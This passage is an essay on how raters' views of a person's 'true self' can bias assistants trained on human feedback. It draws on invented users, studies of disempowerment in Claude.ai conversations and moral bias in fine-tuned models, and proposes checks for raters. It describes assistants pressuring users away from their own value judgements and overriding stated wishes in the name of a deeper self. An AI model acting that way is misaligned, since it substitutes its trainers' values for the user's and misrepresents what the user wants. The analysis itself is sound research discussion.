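By this standard, what the man said in spring counts for a good deal if he would still agree with it after thinking it over. The assistant can't observe him thinking it over, so it would naturally ask whether he still wants to stop. If he says he has changed his mind, the assistant learns only what he thinks an hour before kick-off, which may not be what he would think after reflection.

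## Could true-self judgments bias a value learner?

An assistant can ask a man whether he still wants to stop betting, but what it does with his answer depends partly on the designers who write its rules and the raters who compare its possible replies and mark the better one. Sometimes the rater is another language model. When designers or raters have to decide which of a stranger's conflicting desires is really his own, they may pick the desire they approve of, as participants in the true-self experiments tended to do.

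### From a rater's opinion to a user's value

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants are usually trained on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of replies, a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with the reward model.

Leah, an invented user, believes that a mother should stay at home with her young children, but she misses her job and longs to go back. She tells an assistant this, and there are two possible replies. One helps her plan a return to work, and the other helps her settle into life at home. The developers have told raters to choose the reply that better serves what the user really wants.

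A rater who thinks mothers should feel free to work may see the longing as the real Leah and the belief as something her church taught her. He chooses the first reply, perhaps without noticing that his own opinion influenced him. The training data record only that he preferred it. After enough choices like his, the assistant learns to treat the raters' view of motherhood as a fact about what women in Leah's position want, and it starts helping other women overcome their beliefs.

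Nobody could discover this from the comparisons alone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a choice between two replies doesn't reveal the rater's reason. It also doesn't let raters separate what they personally prefer from what they think would be good for the public.

The choice of raters can change the result. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 80% of liberal raters and 30% of conservative raters call Leah's desire to return to work authentic. If 70% of a company's raters are liberal and 30% are conservative, 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65% of them will call it authentic. If the proportions are reversed, 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45% will. A company that goes by the majority would record in the first case that Leah truly wants to go back, and in the second that she doesn't, although nothing about her has changed. Hiring more raters in the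 same proportions would make either estimate more precise, but it wouldn't remove the difference between them.

Liberals and conservatives disagreed less about Mark. Two pools like these would give about 48% and 35% for the view that only his feelings were his true self, so most raters in either pool would not take that view. But a system that learned from the percentages would still learn partly about the raters.

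Common quality checks may not catch the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers often discard items on which raters disagree, or give them less weight. Developers might discard Leah's case if the raters were politically mixed, but if every rater were liberal, 80% would agree about her and the label would look reliable.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether individual raters are consistent. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. That is a good reason to remove people who answer at random, but consistency checks would miss a rater who always sides with whatever he approves of. The researchers acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass their tests. Someone who always takes "what she really wants" to mean "what would be good for her" would pass too.

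If Leah rated the replies herself, strangers' values would no longer affect the ratings. But Lee and Feldman found that people tend to see their own true selves as good too. If Leah thinks that good mothers stay at home, she may say that the longing isn't really her. Her answer is much better evidence of her convictions than a stranger's opinion, but it may understate how much the job matters to her.

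### Berlin's warning

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a similar mistake in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people, from positive freedom, being one's own master. He thought the idea of self-mastery might be harmless at first, but it suggests that a person has one part that should rule and another that should obey. People come to call the ruling part the "real" self, and someone else may then claim to know what it wants. A government that takes this view can ignore or even torture people in the name of their real selves, and tell them that they are free.

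Berlin accepted that coercion is sometimes justified, for example to protect public health, and may even be for the good of the person coerced. But he objected to the claim that the person has therefore chosen it, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". A doctor may be right to restrain a delirious patient, but the patient is still refusing.

A system that suggests articles is far less dangerous than a tyrant, and Leah can ignore its suggestions. But she can't object to omissions she doesn't know about, and the system may apply the same assumption to millions of other people.

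Berlin's warning applies when the main evidence for someone's hidden wish is that an observer thinks it would be a better wish to have. He was attacking appeals to a self that is "belied by all that they overtly feel and do and say". The warning does not count against every use of a deep self. The unwilling addict says he wants to stop, feels miserable about using and asks a friend to hold his money. A friend who keeps the money is acting on something the addict asked for.

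### Cruel desires

An assistant should also refuse to serve some desires. Suppose a man wants help writing messages that will humiliate his former wife in front of their children. He has planned this for weeks, thinks she deserves it and has no wish to feel differently. The desire is his own according to Frankfurt's and Watson's theories, and probably Sripada's. A rater might prefer a refusal because "deep down he doesn't want to hurt her". The rater would be right to prefer the refusal but would have no evidence for this claim about the man. The assistant should refuse because the messages would hurt the woman and her children.

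The assistant refuses in both cases, but its reason matters because a value learner later reuses what it has inferred about someone. If it has recorded that this man wants at heart to be kind to his former wife, it might later draft a warm apology in his name or help him find out where she lives. A system that had accurately recorded his cruelty would be more careful.

A moral constraint is also much easier to challenge than a claim about what someone wants deep down. If a company says that its assistant won't help anyone humiliate another person, users can argue that the rule is too broad. But if users deny a claim about their deeper wants, the company can treat the denial as a lack of self-knowledge. Berlin insisted that someone who gives up freedom for the sake of justice has still lost freedom, even if the loss was worth it. Similarly, a company that overrides a user's wish for a good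 reason should admit that it has done so.

In rough outline, a proposal by Kirk and colleagues, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss, would let people adapt a model to their own liking within rules set by the community. Such rules can be bad. Designers who disapprove of homosexuality could forbid an assistant to show Lynn anything about lesbian life. But she would at least know that the disapproval was theirs, whereas a system that told her she didn't truly want to see such things would be attributing that disapproval to her.

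### Can a rater recognise an inauthentic judgement?

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to measure how often an assistant might lead people away from their own values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are "inauthentic to their values", or their actions are misaligned with their values. They define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think each person must discover their own.

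The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. This person thinks the forest matters, but a conversation with an assistant unconsciously pressures them into putting economic needs first. The researchers consider the resulting judgement inauthentic. They say it would be equally inauthentic if the pressure had gone the other way, so their definition does not favour either side.

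Applying the definition would require knowing what someone valued before the conversation, which the researchers acknowledge they usually can't tell from transcripts. So they measured the potential for disempowerment instead. For value judgements, they looked for users who let the assistant make moral judgements for them. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,000 or so on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

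Anthropic estimates in its summary that about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements, compared with 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each category. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of any kind most often in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

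Opus based these ratings on signs such as a user asking dozens of times whether he is a good person, or saying that he trusts the assistant's judgement more than his own. The ratings didn't require information about users' authentic values. This largely avoids the good-true-self tendency, because the rating depends on who makes the judgement and not on whether it is a good one. But someone can ask for a verdict and receive one that fits their values perfectly, so the figures estimate how often people delegate moral judgements, not how many of those judgements were inauthentic.

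The rater's own values could still influence the ratings. In one example from the instructions, a user wants to study art but their parents want them to study engineering. Under the instructions, flatly replying that the parents are right is moderate distortion. Flatly telling the user to study art should presumably count just as much, but a rater who believes in following one's passion might not notice the distortion.

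The researchers checked Opus against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. Their ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is not very demanding on a four-level scale, since "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". The comparison also would not reveal any preference for art over engineering that both raters shared.

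The users provided more direct evidence. In about 50 instances, people sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, and many then regretted it. The summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Opus found signs of this kind in 0.018% of conversations. In another 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. It found no cases in which someone had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own. The regrets were about sent messages, so they don't confirm that anyone's values were distorted.

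Regret is better evidence than a stranger's opinion, but it is biased by how things turn out. Many of these messages led to rejection or a quarrel. If a man's borrowed words had won his girlfriend back, he might never have disowned them, even though they would have been no more his own. The researchers also treat a remark such as "I resent that I didn't listen to my gut" as a sign that someone went against their values. That assumes the person's gut feeling reflected those values. Many people believe gut feelings do, but nobody has shown this to be generally true.

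Users nevertheless tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not theirs, but stayed above average when someone had come to believe something false. The result about value judgements is the least certain, because the researchers found no clear example to check that part of their method against. People who leave ratings may also not be typical users.

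If a value learner treats approval as evidence of what people value, it could learn to issue moral verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested a milder version of this worry with 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. When they selected replies using a standard preference model (much the same thing as a reward model), the share of disempowering replies changed little. Training with such a model may not make the problem worse, but it doesn't seem to correct it either.

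The study's screening model also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because the researchers thought an assistant should not empower people to do harm. They were right to justify this moral filter by the potential for harm, without claiming that these users' aims were inauthentic.

### Do language models favour the good side?

Models now do some of the rating, so it matters whether they share people's tendency to see a person's good side as the real one. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, but two studies have examined related judgements.

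The first is about the pattern shown by Knobe's chairman story, that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave 80 short scenarios to three fairly small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The side effect was harmful in half of the scenarios and beneficial in the other half. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional the effect was from 0 to 10.

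The researchers compared each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before fine-tuning, the models' intentionality ratings for harmful and beneficial effects largely overlapped. Afterwards, all three models rated harmful effects as more intentional than beneficial ones. Replacing activity in one critical layer of the fine-tuned model with activity from the original version removed the difference.

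This fits the idea that models pick up moral asymmetries from human feedback, but fine-tuning involves more than human feedback. The original versions may also have been worse at understanding the question, which could have hidden an asymmetry they already had. As with the chairman, a judgement about intention is not a judgement about the true self.

The second study is closer to the subject because it covered motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. All judged a physician who learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models broadly agreed with people about when the physician had the better moral character, but disagreed with them about why the physician had spoken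 up.

In the smaller group, people rated a physician who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others than one who stayed silent (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale), while all five models rated the one who reported it 0.65 to 3.52 points higher. People also rated the physician who reported it as more hostile (+0.66), whereas the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently (−0.38 to +0.49). Averaged over the whole study, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did, and self-interest 0.91 points lower.

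The models' judgments of a good deed were therefore more charitable than people's. That resembles the good-true-self tendency, but the physician was not torn between two attitudes, and nobody asked which motive was truly the physician's own. A model could overestimate the kindness behind good deeds and still treat a cruel person's cruelty as truly their own.

A direct test would keep the structure of a conflict the same and swap its moral content, as in the two stories about Jim and racial equality. In one version, for example, Dana believes eating meat is wrong but feels drawn to it. In the other, she believes it is fine but feels repelled by it. In both, she has felt this way for ten years and wishes the feeling would stop. Researchers would ask a model whether Dana truly wants to eat meat.

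A model that always favors belief would answer no in the first version and yes in the second, while one that always favors feeling would give the opposite answers. If a model answered no both times, it would be favoring vegetarianism, whatever explanation it gave.

The test would need many pairs of stories, because a craving and a feeling of disgust differ in more than their direction. Some pairs should be neutral, such as a choice between two subjects at university. As with human participants, contested issues would work better than theft. It would also help to test what models do, since a model might answer that only Dana can know what she wants and then write her a week of vegetarian menus. The materials and data from Lee and Feldman are public, so researchers could compare models' answers with people's. They would also need new stories, in case the old ones were in the models' training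 data.

### Reducing the bias

Recruiting raters with more varied views would help much more if developers kept each group's answers separate instead of averaging them. An even mix of liberals and conservatives would give an average of 55% in Leah's case, which is no closer to a fact about her than 65% or 45%. A 50-point gap between the groups would show developers that the label depends heavily on who is judging.

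Averaging can also hide disagreement about what a question means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness, which 49% mentioned, was the only value that more than a quarter of them raised. But some of these people wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinions, and others wanted unpopular views. Raters could likewise agree that an assistant should respect what Leah "really wants" but mean different things by it.

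Companies may not be able to get varied raters cheaply by telling a model to answer as different kinds of people. When Wu and Dreher gave their models profiles that matched the human samples in age, gender and student status, the ratings hardly changed. Political profiles might have more effect, but developers would have to check this before relying on them.

Developers could also ask raters for their reasons. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) had five computer science students write down the ideal answer to a difficult request and the considerations that should govern it. One student discovered by doing this how much they cared that a model not present itself as human. If a rater wrote that no mother really wants to stay at home, the developers would see the problem at once. But raters would probably write more often that Leah's feelings show what she wants, since people rarely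 cite goodness as the test of someone's true preference.

It may therefore be better to ask raters what Leah said, how long she has felt this way and what she would be sorry to lose, rather than what she really wants. They could then say separately which reply they think is best. That judgment would still depend on their values, but they would not be presenting it as a description of hers.

Developers can also use content-swapped stories to check human raters. They might show some raters a version in which Leah believes she ought to go back to work but longs to stay at home. If the same group favours her feelings in one version and her belief in the other, its members are probably responding to the outcome. The check would estimate the size of the bias but would not show what Leah wants, so developers could not simply subtract the bias and use what was left.

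Ghafouri and colleagues say that genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, survive changes of wording, fit with related attitudes and predict what people do. These are sensible ways to detect careless answers, but they can't settle which side of a real conflict between attitudes is the person's own. An unwilling addict's wish to stop may be stable for years and still fail to predict what he does, while his craving would easily predict it.

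Leah's answer may also be partly a decision. Brown argues that people live authentically by coming to understand their second-order desires, but also that they form these desires over their lives. If Leah says she has thought about it and wants to be someone who puts her family first, an assistant shouldn't dismiss this because it doesn't fit her earlier messages, but it also shouldn't assume she will never reconsider.

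Often the assistant doesn't need to decide which side is the real Leah. Many participants in one of the abortion experiments declined to make that kind of choice when allowed to. A system could likewise record both that Leah believes she should stay at home and that she misses her job, with the evidence for each. If she asks for help with her CV, it can help without concluding that her belief was never hers.

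Leaving a conflict unresolved is harder when the assistant has to act on one side of it, as when the man who wanted to give up betting asks for tips. The assistant's choice would be easier to justify if it had asked him in spring what he wanted it to do if he later asked for tips. It could then follow the arrangement he had made, and let him change it at a calmer time, without deciding which wish was really his.
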